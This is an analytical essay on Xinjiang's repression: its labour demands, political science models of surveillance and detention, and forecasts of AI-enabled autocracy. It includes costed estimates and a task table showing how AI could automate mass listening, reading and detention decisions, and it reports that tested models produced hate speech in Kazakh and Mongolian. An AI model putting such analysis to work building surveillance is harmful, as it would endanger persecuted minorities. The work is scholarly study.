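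The camp closures only slightly favour the threat and overreach explanations, because a leadership with a lasting aim would also have had good reasons to close the camps. Chen's replacement is weak evidence either way, since regional leaders often move after about five years and Beijing neither disgraced him nor reversed his policies. Most of the evidence for choosing between the explanations comes from the continuing programmes.

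Some developments do little to distinguish between the three explanations. Ma Xingrui's expulsion for corruption and rising tourist numbers are about equally likely under all of them. The same is true of official statements that the strategy in Xinjiang was correct, since almost any government would say that about its own policy. The government says there have been no attacks since 2016, but three men with knives killed five people in Guma county in February 2017. The apparent lack of attacks since then is ambiguous, because it could mean that the threat was small or that repression contained it.

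The result depends most on one disputed number, the chance that a government worried about terrorism would continue the boarding schools and job transfers. A defender of the threat explanation could argue that these programmes are themselves counterterrorism, because they remove the "soil" Xi spoke of. If such a government had a 70 per cent chance of continuing them and then a 50 per cent chance of passing the law, the final figures would be about 50 per cent for a lasting aim, 43 for the threat and 7 for overreach. But this version of the threat explanation predicts decades of assimilation in the name of security, where the original predicted that Beijing would ease off. For Uyghurs, that would be almost the same as a lasting aim.

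A strong initial belief in overreach also changes the result. A reader who began at 60 per cent for overreach by Chen and 20 per cent for each of the other explanations would end at about 40 per cent for overreach and 49 per cent for a lasting aim.

Future events could change these figures again. A leadership with a lasting aim would be unlikely to release large numbers of people imprisoned for religious behaviour early, or to bring back teaching in Uyghur, so either step should considerably raise the probability of the other explanations. Opening new camps without any new attacks would lower it.

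## How much of the repression depended on human labour

In a May 2026 policy paper, Anthropic argued that authoritarian governments have historically been limited by their need for human enforcers, and that powerful AI may end that need. It also claimed that surveillance technology in Xinjiang had already enabled more repression than people could have carried out alone. Both claims are about labour, so this section starts with the number of people who worked on the campaign.

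### Police, home visitors and camp staff

Xinjiang does not publish its police numbers, but its job advertisements show how many it sought to hire. In Chen Quanguo's first 12 months as party secretary, the region advertised 100,680 security posts, compared with about 64,500 in the previous decade. These figures come from *China's Repression and Internment of Uyghurs* (Zenz 2018), testimony to the US Congress based on research with James Leibold. About 86 per cent of the new posts were for assistant police, who patrolled the streets, staffed checkpoints and searched phones. In the first nine months of 2017, Xinjiang advertised about 40 times as many of these jobs per resident as Guangdong.

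Zenz and Leibold estimated that Xinjiang had about 113,000 police in 2017, or 478 for every 100,000 residents, compared with 212 in China as a whole. East Germany had about 453 in 1989, not counting its secret police, the Stasi. Zenz and Leibold based their estimate on job advertisements, assuming that three quarters of the advertised jobs were filled and that the force lost 3 per cent of its officers each year. The estimate could easily be off by a fifth, because it also starts from a guess about the size of the force in 2007.

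The new jobs paid well and required little education. Zenz and Leibold (2019) argue in *Securitizing Xinjiang* that the hiring was itself a way to keep the region stable, because it gave work to poorer Uyghurs and used them to police their own people. In three recruitment drives in Kashgar prefecture, 83 per cent of recruits were Uyghurs.

Many other people helped the police. Urumqi's 6,281 small policing zones, or grids, had an estimated 86,000 staff, including officers, assistants and volunteers, or about one for every 40 residents. Elsewhere in China, a grid usually has about 1,000 residents and one paid attendant, though the two counts may not include the same kinds of helper.

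Home visits involved even more people. Human Rights Watch reported in 2018 that the authorities had mobilised more than a million officials to stay with families, mostly in the countryside. From early 2018, it said, officials were to spend at least five days with their hosts every two months. They lectured the families on party policy and collected information about their lives and political views. If a million officials each stayed 30 days a year, they did as much work as 120,000 full-time staff, slightly more than Zenz and Leibold's estimate for the entire police force.

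Nobody outside the government has a reliable total for camp staff. *Recruiting Loyal Stabilisers*, an article in the Made in China Journal, reports that the growth of the camps and detention centres created a need for more assistant police. The party's operating manual also required staff to teach, score and watch detainees at all hours. At one guard or teacher for every ten detainees, a million detainees would have needed about 100,000 staff. That ratio is an assumption, and some of these staff were police whom Zenz and Leibold had already counted. Even so, the campaign probably took the full-time work of more than 200,000 people.

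### Minxin Pei's case for people over machines

The political scientist Minxin Pei makes a similar argument about China as a whole in his 2024 book *The Sentinel State*. He used yearbooks in which most of China's nearly 3,000 county-level governments report on their work, including policing, and concluded that labour and organisation are the backbone of Chinese surveillance (China Leadership Monitor, *CLM Insights Interview with Minxin Pei*, 2024).

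China has few formal secret police for its population. Pei estimates that the main domestic security agency has about 100,000 agents. The Stasi had 91,000 full-time officers for a far smaller population, and at the same ratio China would need 8.4 million, according to The Diplomat's *The Sentinel State* (2024).

The party makes up the difference with informants. Pei estimates that China has between 9.8 and 15.4 million of the most common kind, most of them unpaid. About 97 per cent of what they report is general news about local life, which helps officials notice trouble early, and about 3 per cent concerns people the party regards as enemies.

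The police also recruit their own spies. Pei told Cheung (2024), in the interview *Minxin Pei on China's Surveillance State*, that he had found details about them in a police gazette from Shaanxi province. Of these spies, about 10 per cent infiltrated criminal gangs, dissident groups and underground churches, 40 per cent watched places such as railway stations and libraries, and the rest passed on whatever they heard.

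Pei estimates that the two main watch lists, "key populations" and key individuals, cover between 7.3 and 12.7 million people, or just under 1 per cent of the population. The police run the first list and have to check regularly on everyone on it. Asia Experts Forum's *Professor Minxin Pei on his book “The Sentinel State”* describes this work as very labour-intensive. Around politically sensitive dates, officials may assign five people to watch one target. Watching everyone on both lists this way would take between 37 and 64 million people, so officials can do it for only some of them.

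Pei thinks the surveillance depends on the party's organisation. The party's political and legal committees divide the work among police, universities, neighbourhood committees and state companies, and the party can reward or punish almost anyone it asks for help. A foreign dictator who bought the same cameras would still lack this organisation. Pei also considers the cameras fairly easy to defeat, since a mask or a hat makes face recognition much harder. Informants are harder to avoid because people cannot tell which of their colleagues is one.

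Pei's sources probably make labour look more important than it is. County officials may boast in a yearbook about how many informants they recruited, but they will not explain classified software there. Pei acknowledges that outsiders know little about how the high-tech part of the surveillance system works. With these sources, he would have found a great deal of human labour even if computers were doing much of the useful work.

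Pei warns that the national system could be overwhelmed if the share of people it had to watch rose from 1 to 2 per cent. In Xinjiang the authorities watched far more than 2 per cent by adding staff. Matching Xinjiang's number of police per resident across China would take about 3.7 million more officers. Home stays at Xinjiang's rate would take about 60 million officials, more than half the party's membership. These figures support the forecast's third premise, that shortages limited the repression, at least if Beijing might want to treat the whole country like Xinjiang.

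### What the machines added

Staff numbers do not show how much each person got done. Pei himself says technology makes Chinese surveillance much more powerful than the Stasi's. He says that when someone travels from Beijing to Shanghai and switches on their phone, the Shanghai police immediately know that person's location.

In Xinjiang, comparing lists saved the most labour. The IJOP cut the 1.87 million Uyghur users of the file-sharing app Zapya to 40,557 names. Without it, officials would have had to check 46 times as many people or choose some arbitrarily. At ten minutes each, the 11 million phone searches in Urumqi would have taken about 1.8 million hours by hand, enough to occupy more than 1,200 officers full time for nine months.

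The surveillance systems also created work, because officials had to visit each person flagged. In one week of June 2017 they were unable to detain 5,508 of the people flagged, and one official said some inquiries later became careless because there were too many. Hiring rose along with spending on equipment. Investment in information technology in Xinjiang doubled to 10.1 billion yuan in 2014, the same year the region began advertising jobs for people to watch surveillance video.

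There were never enough people to watch the cameras. By 2016 Urumqi had more than 160,000 cameras and about 1,000 people to monitor them around the clock. If they worked in three shifts, each person on duty would have had about 480 cameras. Nobody can watch that many, so police could have used most of the footage only after something had happened.

Anthropic is therefore right that computers let the authorities watch more people than human beings could have watched alone. Its claim is weaker if it also covers the detentions. In February 1944 the Soviet Union deported almost half a million Chechens and Ingush in about a week, with around 100,000 troops and no computers. A state can round up an entire people with lists of names and enough soldiers, but it needs much more information to choose a tenth of them to detain and keep track of the rest at home.

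The repression may also need fewer people once the system is established. Asianet Newsable's *Ex-Chinese cop details Uyghur forced labour, repression in Xinjiang* reports that the World Uyghur Congress, an advocacy group, cited a former police officer's account to argue that the authorities reduced visible policing after 2021 but kept detention quotas. One witness cannot show how much labour this saved, but residents who remember the 2017 crackdown probably need less watching to keep them quiet.

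### The official who released 7,000 people

The people who carry out repression can also limit it by refusing. The best-known case in Xinjiang is Wang Yongzhi, the party secretary of Yarkand, a southern county. He was enthusiastic at first. According to The Conversation's *Leaked documents on Uighur detention camps in China*, he built two large detention centres, one the size of 50 basketball courts, and doubled spending on items such as checkpoints and surveillance.

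Then he quietly released more than 7,000 of the county's 20,000 detainees, according to Quartz's *China sees online tributes to official who freed Uyghurs in Xinjiang*. The party removed him in 2017 and later condemned his "brazen defiance". Officials across the region received reports accusing him of corruption, along with a signed confession that was probably coerced, according to The China Project's *Rare leaked documents detail China's abuse of Muslims in Xinjiang* (2019).

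The Conversation portrays him as a careerist, because mass detention threatened the economic growth and social harmony on which his promotion depended. That may be right, but it relies heavily on his confession, and a man confessing under pressure would have had good reason to leave out any moral objection. An AFP report carried by NDTV adds that he feared rounding up so many people would "knowingly fan conflict".

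The party distrusted other officials besides Wang. The New York Times reported that in 2017 it opened more than 12,000 investigations into party members in Xinjiang over the "fight against separatism", more than 20 times as many as the year before. Officials could get into trouble for lacking enthusiasm or for praying, so not all of these members had refused an order. Ahat Sayit, the Uyghur chief of Wang's county, was arrested in 2017 and sentenced to 20 years for being "two-faced", according to Radio Free Asia's *Former Uyghur official confirmed serving jail sentence for ‘two-faced’ actions*. In 2014 he had appealed to soldiers not to shoot two Uyghur officials.

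Ordinary officers could not easily refuse. Several of Zenz's sources said that superiors threatened to send minority police to the camps if they tried to resign, and an assistant policeman in Kizilsu described this problem on a legal advice website. Tobin's study of the Xinjiang Papers describes how the authorities also tested local officials on their "stability knowledge". After the 2020 school protests in Inner Mongolia, the party purged ethnic Mongolian officials it considered half-hearted, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *China's New Ethnic Unity Law*.

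Refusal did little to limit the number of people detained. Wang's releases freed about a third of Yarkand's detainees, though outsiders do not know for how long, and made up less than 1 per cent of the roughly one million people detained across the region. Amodei's point about human limits may still hold for worse abuses, such as mass killing. Many officials in Xinjiang detained people when Beijing asked them to, but they were not asked to carry out mass killing, so their obedience does not show whether they would have done so.

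Human enforcers also cause problems for the party without openly refusing orders. They skip inquiries, fill in forms carelessly and talk to journalists. A member of the political establishment leaked the Xinjiang Papers, hoping that China's leaders would not escape blame. Software has no motive to do any of this, although careless administrators have left several Chinese police databases open to anyone.

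AI could reduce these problems long before it replaces any police. A system that read every case file as it changed could flag within a day or two that a county was releasing unusual numbers of people, or that an official was clearing everyone he visited. Wang could hardly have released 7,000 people quietly under such a system.

### Which of these jobs AI can do

The table divides the work into seven tasks. The AI column is a judgement about what systems available in late 2026 could do, and does not mean that police in Xinjiang use them this way.

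| Task | Who did it in Xinjiang | What AI can do now | What still needs people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Listening | Informants, neighbours, visiting officials | Turn recorded speech into text and pick out topics | Installing microphones, checking unclear passages |
| Reading | Police and censors | Sort and summarise huge numbers of messages | Checking jokes, coded language and weaker translations |
| Matching | Mostly computers already | Compare faces, phones, cars and documents | Dealing with false matches |
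| Deciding | Police and party officials | Recommend an outcome and write the reasons | Approving it, if the party wants a person to be responsible |
| Visiting | Over a million officials | Question people by phone | Entering homes and seeing who is there |
| Arresting | Police | Find the person | Almost all of it |
| Guarding | Police, assistants and camp staff | Watch cells on camera and raise an alarm | Opening doors, moving and feeding detainees, using force |

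Most of the people who carried out the repression in Xinjiang worked on the last three tasks, where AI helps least. Few spent their days listening to recordings or reading messages, because the authorities could never have hired enough people to cover the population. AI that can do this work would therefore replace relatively few workers. It would mainly let the authorities do a great deal of monitoring that nobody does now.

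Minority languages are one of the weaker points of AI content policing. In *The Role of AI in Enforcing China's Ethnic Unity Law* (ChinaTalk newsletter, November 2026), Lopez and Ottinger report that the models Lopez tested still wrote hate speech when he asked for it in languages such as Kazakh and Mongolian. They conclude that AI is worse at policing content than many people assume, and that the state's progress with minority languages has not reached commercial models.

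The test reveals more about the models' safeguards than about their ability to understand Kazakh, because a model has to know a language fairly well to write hate speech in it. The models seem to lack training to refuse such requests in Kazakh, which would not stop police from using them to search messages. Police may also have better tools than the public, since the state is paying for models in Uyghur and three other minority languages. Korea JoongAng Daily (2025) reports that these are meant to help monitor video and audio as well as text. Kazakh, which more than a million people in Xinjiang speak, is not among the four.

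Deciding whom to detain is probably the easiest human task to hand over to AI. Officials in Xinjiang sent people to camps based on tags, quotas and short forms, and a language model could easily apply the same crude rules. The party could use the model's decisions even if they were unfair or inaccurate.

### Listening to 13 million people

Suppose the authorities wanted to review an hour of speech a day from each of the roughly 13 million Uyghurs and other Turkic Muslims in Xinjiang. This would take about 1.6 million people listening eight hours a day, seven days a week, or 2.3 million working five days a week, which is more than any government would hire for the task.

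If one modern AI chip can transcribe 100 hours of speech in an hour, a cautious figure for current software, the transcription would take about 5,400 chips running all day. An hour of conversation might come to 20,000 tokens, the small pieces of text that a language model reads. If one chip running a fairly small model can read 10,000 tokens a second, reading all the transcripts would take about 300 more chips.

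Renting the 5,700 chips at two dollars an hour each would cost about 100 million dollars a year, or 700 million yuan. Paying 1.6 million listeners 50,000 yuan each would cost about 80 billion yuan, more than 100 times as much. The chips would also cost only about 3 per cent of the 24 billion yuan that Xinjiang planned to invest in information technology in 2017. Chinese companies already own many times 5,700 such chips, so American export controls would have trouble preventing this use of AI even if my figures were too low by a factor of ten.

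Collecting the audio would be harder than processing it. Phone calls already pass through state-owned networks, but most people do not spend an hour a day on the phone. The authorities would have to record conversations in homes and workplaces, perhaps by forcing people to keep an app running, as they did with Jingwang Weishi. Uyghur transcripts would also contain more mistakes than Mandarin ones, and people who knew about the recording would be careful about what they said.

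Police would then have to act on what the system found. If it flagged one hour of speech in every thousand, they would get 13,000 alerts a day. Sending two officers to each alert for two hours would take about 6,500 officers, or 6 per cent of the force that Zenz and Leibold estimated. If it flagged one hour in a hundred, the visits would take 65,000 officers, more than half the force. The lower figure is more realistic, because a second model could check the alerts and discard the weaker ones before police responded.

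Detention would take much more labour. If police detained one person for every ten of the 13,000 daily alerts, they would lock up about 475,000 people in a year. At one staff member for every ten detainees, holding them all would take more than 47,000 guards and other staff.

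## Whether better surveillance leads to less detention or more

A system that could listen to 13 million people would give the police in Xinjiang far more names than they have now. They might detain more people, or stop detaining whole categories of people because they could identify the individuals they wanted. Political scientists have found evidence for both, nearly all of it from before police had language models.

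### Punishing whole groups in Saddam Hussein's Iraq

The case that better surveillance leads to less detention comes from Iraq. In *State of Repression* (2018), Lisa Blaydes uses files taken from the Ba'th Party's headquarters after the American invasion of 2003 to argue that Saddam Hussein's regime punished people more precisely where it knew more about them. In communities close to its own base, the party could usually find and punish the person behind an act of defiance. The Kurds lived far from that base and spoke another language, so the regime struggled to monitor them and punished them collectively. Its 1988 Anfal campaign destroyed Kurdish villages and killed tens of thousands of people.

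Collective punishment also created new enemies. Musings on Iraq's *Review Lisa Blaydes, State Of Repression* (2025) explains that it shaped political identities, because people the regime punished as a group came to see themselves as one. Recruiting informants from such a group is presumably even harder.

Like the Kurds in Blaydes's account, the Uyghurs live far from the capital, and most of their rulers cannot speak their language. If the same logic applies, a state that could read every Uyghur message would have less reason to detain people because of the year they were born.

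### Cameras, arrests and welfare in Chinese counties

Xu Xu (2020), in *To Repress or to Co-opt?*, expects better information to make life worse for citizens. Xu, who also worked on the experiment with students' views of social credit, starts from a dictator facing a few radicals and many moderates. Everyone hides their opinions, so the dictator cannot tell them apart. A large protest needs both groups, which gives the dictator two ways to prevent one:

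- Arrest the radicals. This is cheap, but only if the police can find them.
- Spend money on welfare and public services for everybody, so that the moderates stay at home. This is expensive, but the dictator does not need to know who anybody is.

In a formal model, a dictator who has little chance of identifying radicals spends on welfare. Once that chance is high enough, arrests become cheaper than welfare, so the dictator arrests more people and spends less on everyone else.

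Xu tested this on about 2,860 Chinese counties, using the uneven rollout of the Golden Shield Project. About 40 prefectures finished the first phase, mainly databases and identity checks, by 2005, and about 280 finished later. The difference-in-differences method compares the change in spending in the early counties with the change in the others over the same years. It works only if spending in both groups would otherwise have followed the same trend.

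Counties with a finished surveillance system spent 11.6 per cent more on police, prosecutors and courts. A second method, which accounts for counties' earlier spending, put the increase at 3.6 per cent, and Xu treats the two figures as upper and lower bounds. Spending on welfare and agriculture grew more slowly in these counties than elsewhere. The shortfall across welfare, education and agriculture was about 60 per cent larger than the extra security spending, so officials had not simply moved money between budgets.

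To study arrests, Xu used a later phase that put street cameras in 660 pilot counties and districts between 2008 and 2012, and a US congressional commission's list of political prisoners. Once the cameras were installed, each pilot county had about 0.095 more political detentions a year. The average was only 0.13, so Xu describes this as almost a doubling. The result holds when Xinjiang, Tibet and Beijing are excluded, so the harshest regions don't account for it.

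The increase is also very small in absolute terms, at one extra known prisoner per pilot county every ten years, or about 60 a year across all 660 counties. The list contains only cases that human rights groups heard about, and it has 4,531 usable cases from 12 years. Officials in southern Xinjiang sent more than three times that many people to camps in one week of June 2017.

The figures on public goods should also be read with caution. In pilot counties the grain harvest was almost 5 per cent lower than it would otherwise have been, and the oil crop harvest more than 10 per cent lower. Xu takes this as a sign of reduced public investment. But street cameras in towns seem an unlikely cause of a poor harvest, and the pilot counties may have been losing farmland faster than the rest. Security spending is also an imperfect measure of repression. *Strength in Numbers?* (Dragu and Gieczewski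 2024) shows with a formal model that higher spending can go with weaker repression if the security services are corrupt.

By 2017 the gap in political prisoners between pilot counties and other counties had closed. Xu suggests that the police may already have arrested most of the dissidents or that people may have learned to hide, but cannot test either explanation.

### The same test can raise or lower detention

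Blaydes and Xu disagree less than they seem to, because they study governments that were already using different methods of control. Saddam was punishing whole communities, so better information would have let him punish fewer people. The Chinese county officials were relying partly on welfare, and better information helped them identify people to arrest. Xu also cites research by Martin Dimitrov and Joseph Sassoon, who found that communist Bulgaria replaced mass repression with surveillance and selective arrests as its secret police learned more about individuals.

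The same improvement in surveillance can reduce detention or increase it, as some arithmetic shows. The invented region used earlier has 10 million people, of whom 1,000 (1 in 10,000) are dangerous. The police have a test that is right 99 per cent of the time, and they give everyone it flags a second, independent check of the same quality. Officials detain anyone whose chance of being dangerous is above a certain level.

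| Officials detain people whose risk is above | Detained with no test | Detained after the test | Detained after the test and the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 50 | 0 | 0 | about 2,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0 | about 101,000 | about 2,000 |
| 1 in 20,000 | 10 million | about 101,000 | about 101,000 |

Before any test, each person's risk is 1 in 10,000. A positive test raises it to about 1 in 100, and a positive follow-up check raises it to about 1 in 2. If the check clears the person instead, the two results cancel out and the risk returns to 1 in 10,000.

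Officials who detain anyone whose risk is at least 1 in 1,000 lock up nobody when they have no information, 101,000 people after the test, and 2,000 after the check. At that threshold, mediocre surveillance leads to more detention than none. Officials who detain at a risk of 1 in 20,000 would imprison everyone without the test, so the test spares 9.9 million people. The check then frees nobody, because the people it clears still have a risk of 1 in 10,000, which is above the threshold.

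The June 2017 instructions, under which officials sent people to camps if they could not clear them of suspicion, put Xinjiang close to the bottom row. Local officials had good reason to follow them. An official faced no penalty for detaining a harmless farmer, but missing an attacker could end his career. So could releasing detainees, as Wang Yongzhi found in Yarkand. More accurate software would not change these incentives.

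### What happens when prevention gets cheaper

The literature on preventive repression treats it as a contest in which each side anticipates the other. *Preventive Repression* (Dragu and Przeworski 2018) examines relations within the government. The ruler wants to stop opponents from organising but has to rely on security agents, who decide how hard to work at it. The agents can also serve their own interests by using their political influence to take a bigger share of what the ruler gains from power ("politics"), or by making money in ways that do not reduce the ruler's share ("corruption").

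"Preventive Repression: Two Types of Moral Hazard" reaches the surprising conclusion that a ruler is more likely to stay in power when security agents can profit only through politics, by using their influence to claim a share of the ruler's gains, than when they can also profit from corruption. In a simplified version, the ruler's gains are *R*, the agents take a share *s*, and the ruler survives with probability *S(r)*, which rises with the agents' effort *r*. The agents can then expect *s × R × S(r)*, minus the burden of their effort. They get their share only if the ruler survives, so they work hard. If they can also take bribes from detainees' families, part of their income no longer depends on doing the job well, and they have less reason to work hard.

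Although their model is not about technology, it suggests that a ruler who used AI to catch corrupt police would become safer even if the AI never identified a dissident.

*Digital Authoritarianism and the Future of Human Rights* (Dragu and Lupu, 2020) includes technology in its model. A government chooses how much effort *r* to put into prevention, which works with probability *S(r)*, and an opposition group chooses how much effort *p* to put into mobilising. New technology makes effort easier for both sides, since the phone that helps protesters organise also helps police track them.

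Dragu and Lupu find that better technology increases preventive repression and makes it more likely to work, even though organising has become easier. When the opposition tries harder, the government has more to fear and represses more, but more repression leads the opposition to see less point in trying and do less.

An example much simpler than their model gives the same pattern. Let *S(r) = r*, and let *p* be the chance that the opposition wins if it manages to organise. The government then falls with probability *(1 − r) × p*. Let the government's effort cost *g × r²/2* and the opposition's cost *k × p²/2*, and let holding power be worth 1 to each side. Each side adds effort until a little more would cost as much as it gains, so *g × r = p* and *k × p = 1 − r*. Solving these gives *r = 1/(1 + gk)* and *p = g/(1 + gk)*.

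| Costs | Prevention works | Opposition's effort | Government falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old technology (*g* = 2, *k* = 2) | 20% | 0.40 | 32% |
| Both costs halve | 50% | 0.50 | 25% |
| Only the opposition's cost halves | 33% | 0.67 | 44% |
| Only the government's cost halves | 33% | 0.33 | 22% |

A government would never willingly allow a technology that helped only its opponents, and it does best when it can choose which technologies to allow. China makes such choices, as its police have cameras and phone records, while officials in Xinjiang treated having WhatsApp as grounds for suspicion.

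These models show what follows from their assumptions, but they do not prove that governments behave this way. Their *r* covers everything a government does to stop people organising, including censorship and surveillance, so a government could raise *r* while holding fewer prisoners.

### Facial recognition and protest

The most detailed evidence that AI helps the party prevent unrest comes from *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023). It combines data on almost three million Chinese government contracts from 2013 to 2019 with data on 9,267 episodes of unrest that news sources reported between 2014 and 2020. It also identifies 7,837 Chinese companies working on facial recognition.

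Local police bought more facial-recognition AI in the quarter after unrest in their area. That makes it hard to tell whether the purchases worked, because the places with the most AI are also the places with the most unrest. Beraja and colleagues addressed this by using the weather, which can help predict unrest but doesn't lead police to buy AI that day. A statistical procedure searched 18 weather measures, including thunder, rain and visibility, for the combinations that best predicted unrest on days when people were also protesting elsewhere in China. The researchers could then compare how much unrest occurred on similar days in places whose police already had a lot of AI and in places whose police had little.

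Weather that favoured protest had about a quarter less effect on protest where the police's stock of AI was one standard deviation larger. Where police had also bought high-resolution cameras, it had about half the effect. Cameras alone made no difference, and neither did AI bought by hospitals, schools and other public bodies, which suggests that the reduction comes from policing rather than from cities being better run in general.

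The result is less firm than those fractions imply. In two of the four versions of the main test, it is statistically significant only at the 10 per cent level. Only about a quarter of the recorded events were protests, and the rest were public demands and threats, such as boycott threats. Beraja and colleagues did not measure arrests, so the AI may have worked by frightening people, or by helping police break up gatherings early or imprison organisers. Their main analysis also leaves out provincial government contracts, which made up almost 40 per cent of police AI contracts in Xinjiang.

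Police hired fewer people in the year after they bought AI, and more of the new recruits had desk jobs. In Xinjiang, however, police hiring and equipment budgets rose together in 2017, so the equipment was not being used to save on staff.

The companies benefited as well. Within two years of its first police contract in an area with recent unrest, a firm had produced about ten more software products, an increase of 49 per cent, some of them for commercial customers. Such firms also became three times as likely to start exporting. Other firms showed no detectable losses. Beraja and colleagues conclude that repression and innovation can reinforce each other, though they do not claim that China's stability rests mainly on AI. Their findings weaken the hope that a repressive government will fall behind in technology, at least in a technology that its police want to buy.

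### Why data and detention grew together in Xinjiang

In Xinjiang, surveillance and the camps expanded at the same time. This counts against any simple claim that good data replaces mass detention, but does not show that the data caused the detentions.

Much of the evidence suggests that officials detained people because they knew too little about them. They treated people who were hard to check as more dangerous and relied on crude signs of risk. Xi complained in 2014 that intelligence in the region was weak. If ignorance was the main cause, better AI might have led to fewer detentions.

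Other evidence suggests that the data helped officials detain more people. Ms. T was in a camp because of four phone calls that officials could not have known about without phone records. This fits Xu's theory well. So does Xi's view in 2014 that economic growth had not made Xinjiang stable, which is roughly what a ruler would say before relying less on benefits and more on force. In practice the party used both, continuing job schemes and new schools alongside the camps.

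Quotas explain the scale of detention better than surveillance does. The phone searches in Urumqi found banned files on about 0.1 per cent of phones, while the authorities in Konasheher detained about 12 per cent of adults. The comparison is loose, because Urumqi has many Han residents and the app looked for only one kind of evidence. Still, officials kept filling the camps even though the searches had given them no reason to think that extremist material was common.

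The large differences between prefectures in June 2017 support the same conclusion, because officials in Hotan and Kizilsu were using the same platform. The former official's account of arrest quotas also supports it, though testimony like his is weaker evidence than a leaked order. Outsiders do not know how often Beijing, rather than the region or the prefectures, set the targets.

Most likely, political decisions set the number of detainees, and the data mostly determined who they were and gave officials a reason to put in the paperwork. If so, more capable AI would have changed who was detained much more than how many. It would also have made a larger target easier to meet, if Beijing had wanted one.

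### After 2019

When the authorities closed the camps, they kept the surveillance, as Blaydes's argument would predict. But the other likely reasons for the closures, such as cost and foreign criticism, are equally consistent with this. Prison sentences also increased, so detention fell less than the closures suggest.

The order of events shows that the party no longer needed mass camps to keep Xinjiang quiet. Dragu and Lupu's model offers a reason. Once people believe that police will discover any attempt to organise, few try, so police have fewer people to arrest. But nobody can tell how much of people's fear of organising came from the cameras and how much from the memory of the mass detentions of 2017. If it was mostly memory, surveillance without the camps would not have been enough to keep the region quiet.

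Fear of surveillance can also wear off. Chen and Zhan argue from Chinese evidence, in *Does digital surveillance boost citizen compliance?*, that constant monitoring makes people follow rules without direct force, because they watch themselves and one another. They argue that people comply less over time, as they get used to being monitored and reconsider how likely they are to be punished. The short precautionary detentions that a former police officer described, which continued until at least 2023, would help keep the threat of punishment believable. The officer mentioned only precaution and quotas, so it is a guess that the detentions were meant to do this.

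### Why counting prisoners can mislead

Fewer prisoners can mean that a government has become less repressive, or that it has become so good at repression that it rarely has to imprison anyone.

Suppose that 100,000 people in a region study the Quran without permission, and that police catch one in ten and send everyone they catch to a camp. That makes 10,000 detainees. Then surveillance improves until police catch nine in ten, and only 1,000 people still take the risk. The number of detainees falls by 91 per cent, to 900, while the number of people studying falls by 99 per cent. If the last 1,000 also gave up, there would be no detainees. There would also be none if the government stopped punishing religious study, but then 100,000 people would still be studying.

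The same problem affects research on repression more widely. Ritter and Conrad argue in *Preventing and Responding to Dissent* that when governments act before protests form, the protests researchers can observe are a poor guide to how much the government represses. Dragu and Lupu give the example of police who shoot nobody because nobody protests, and write that society would have to decide whether that is a success or a failure for human rights.

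What people dare to do is a better measure of repression than the number of prisoners alone. In Xinjiang, useful signs include how many Uyghurs phone relatives abroad, how many young people attend a mosque, whether parents refuse boarding-school places when they can, and whether former detainees talk about the camps. Outsiders can learn about some of these, such as the phone calls, by asking families abroad. If the number of prisoners fell and these activities recovered, that would be good evidence of less repression. So far, researchers have documented the closure of the camps much better than any such recovery.

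### When fear spoils the data

Blaydes and Xu both assume that surveillance gives rulers accurate information. In their *Foreign Affairs* essay "Spirals of Delusion", Farrell, Newman and Wallace (2022) doubt that AI will do this for dictators. Frightened people hide what they think, and censors delete much of what they do say. An AI system that learns from such data will tend to repeat leaders' own beliefs back to them. In a democracy, elections and a free press can expose these mistakes, but a dictator may never notice them, or may find them hard to correct.

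Xinjiang's records would be terrible training data for such a system because they are full of careless inquiries and trivial tips. A model trained on the Aksu list would learn to treat calls from abroad and large families as signs of extremism. It would then flag more people with relatives abroad or large families. Each new detention would look like a correct prediction, so the model might appear extremely accurate when tested against police files.

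Repression can also make dissent harder to detect. Xu notes that arrests teach people to conceal their views, which gives governments a reason to keep repression quiet. Since 2019 the authorities in Xinjiang have removed much of the visible apparatus of repression, and people who do not notice police watching them are more likely to speak freely.

But fear makes some kinds of data much less reliable than others. Faking months of phone locations, card payments and journeys is much harder than praising the party in a questionnaire. Some residents of Urumqi went back to old phones, but they still had to pass checkpoints. Police can find out fairly reliably where somebody was on a given day, even when they don't know what that person believes. The argument in *Spirals of Delusion* is therefore stronger for a leader trying to judge how popular a policy is than for a police officer looking for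 a named person.

Language models may also weaken Farrell and colleagues' argument. Their essay came out shortly before ChatGPT, when most discussion of AI was about systems that sorted people or made predictions. Current models learn from text written all over the world, including much that Chinese censors would delete. The party makes companies restrict what their public chatbots can say, but it could let its own analysts use a version without those restrictions. Analysts might not dare to pass on unwelcome answers, though, since the party investigated thousands of its members in Xinjiang in 2017 for lacking commitment.

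Bad information endangers the ruler, who may fail to see unrest coming or may create it by punishing loyal people. It does little to protect anyone else, because officials can detain people on very weak evidence, as they did in Xinjiang.

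## What the record predicts about a party-state with decisive AI capability

In Xinjiang the party-state acted while it feared unrest, needed hundreds of thousands of staff and traded with countries that disapproved. The fifth premise is about a party-state with decisive AI capability and none of these problems. Anyone predicting what it would do has to extrapolate from a time when others could still resist it.

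### Why Amodei, Anthropic and Aschenbrenner expect the worst

Amodei ranks the actors he fears by their access to AI, their political power and their history of repression. He puts the party first because China is second only to the United States in AI, its government is autocratic, and its police already run a high-tech surveillance system. He writes that the party has "hands down the clearest path" to AI-enabled totalitarian rule, and that this may be the default outcome inside China. Next on his list are democracies with strong AI, then undemocratic countries with large data centres, then AI companies, including his own.

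Besides autonomous weapons and surveillance, Amodei worries about strategic advice from a "virtual Bismarck" and about propaganda. He thinks an AI agent that had spent years learning about people could persuade many or most of them to adopt any ideology. Such an agent would suit the party's aims in Xinjiang, where camp staff tried to change detainees' beliefs by making them memorise party texts for hours. If an AI agent could change people's beliefs instead, the party could release the prisoners and still achieve that aim.

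Amodei also answers some objections. He is not confident that nuclear weapons would deter an AI-armed conqueror, because powerful AI might find hidden submarines or manipulate the people who operate the weapons. Other countries could build defences, but only with comparable AI, and the leader might pull ahead as each generation of its AI helped to build the next. Even if several powers stayed level, each could still repress its own people, who would not have powerful AI.

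This last point matters most for people in China, because the party would not have to overtake America to become unbeatable at home.

This part of Amodei's essay mentions the Uyghurs only in a parenthesis. His argument rests mainly on the combination of strong AI and autocracy, so someone who thinks Xinjiang was a one-off could still accept much of it.

Anthropic describes two scenarios for 2028. In one, American models are 12 to 24 months ahead and democracies set the rules for AI. In the other, Chinese laboratories are only a few months behind and the best models make large-scale automated repression possible. To bring about the first, the company wants the US government to stop chip smuggling and Chinese firms' use of foreign data centres, punish "distillation" (training a model on the answers of a rival's model), and promote exports of American AI.

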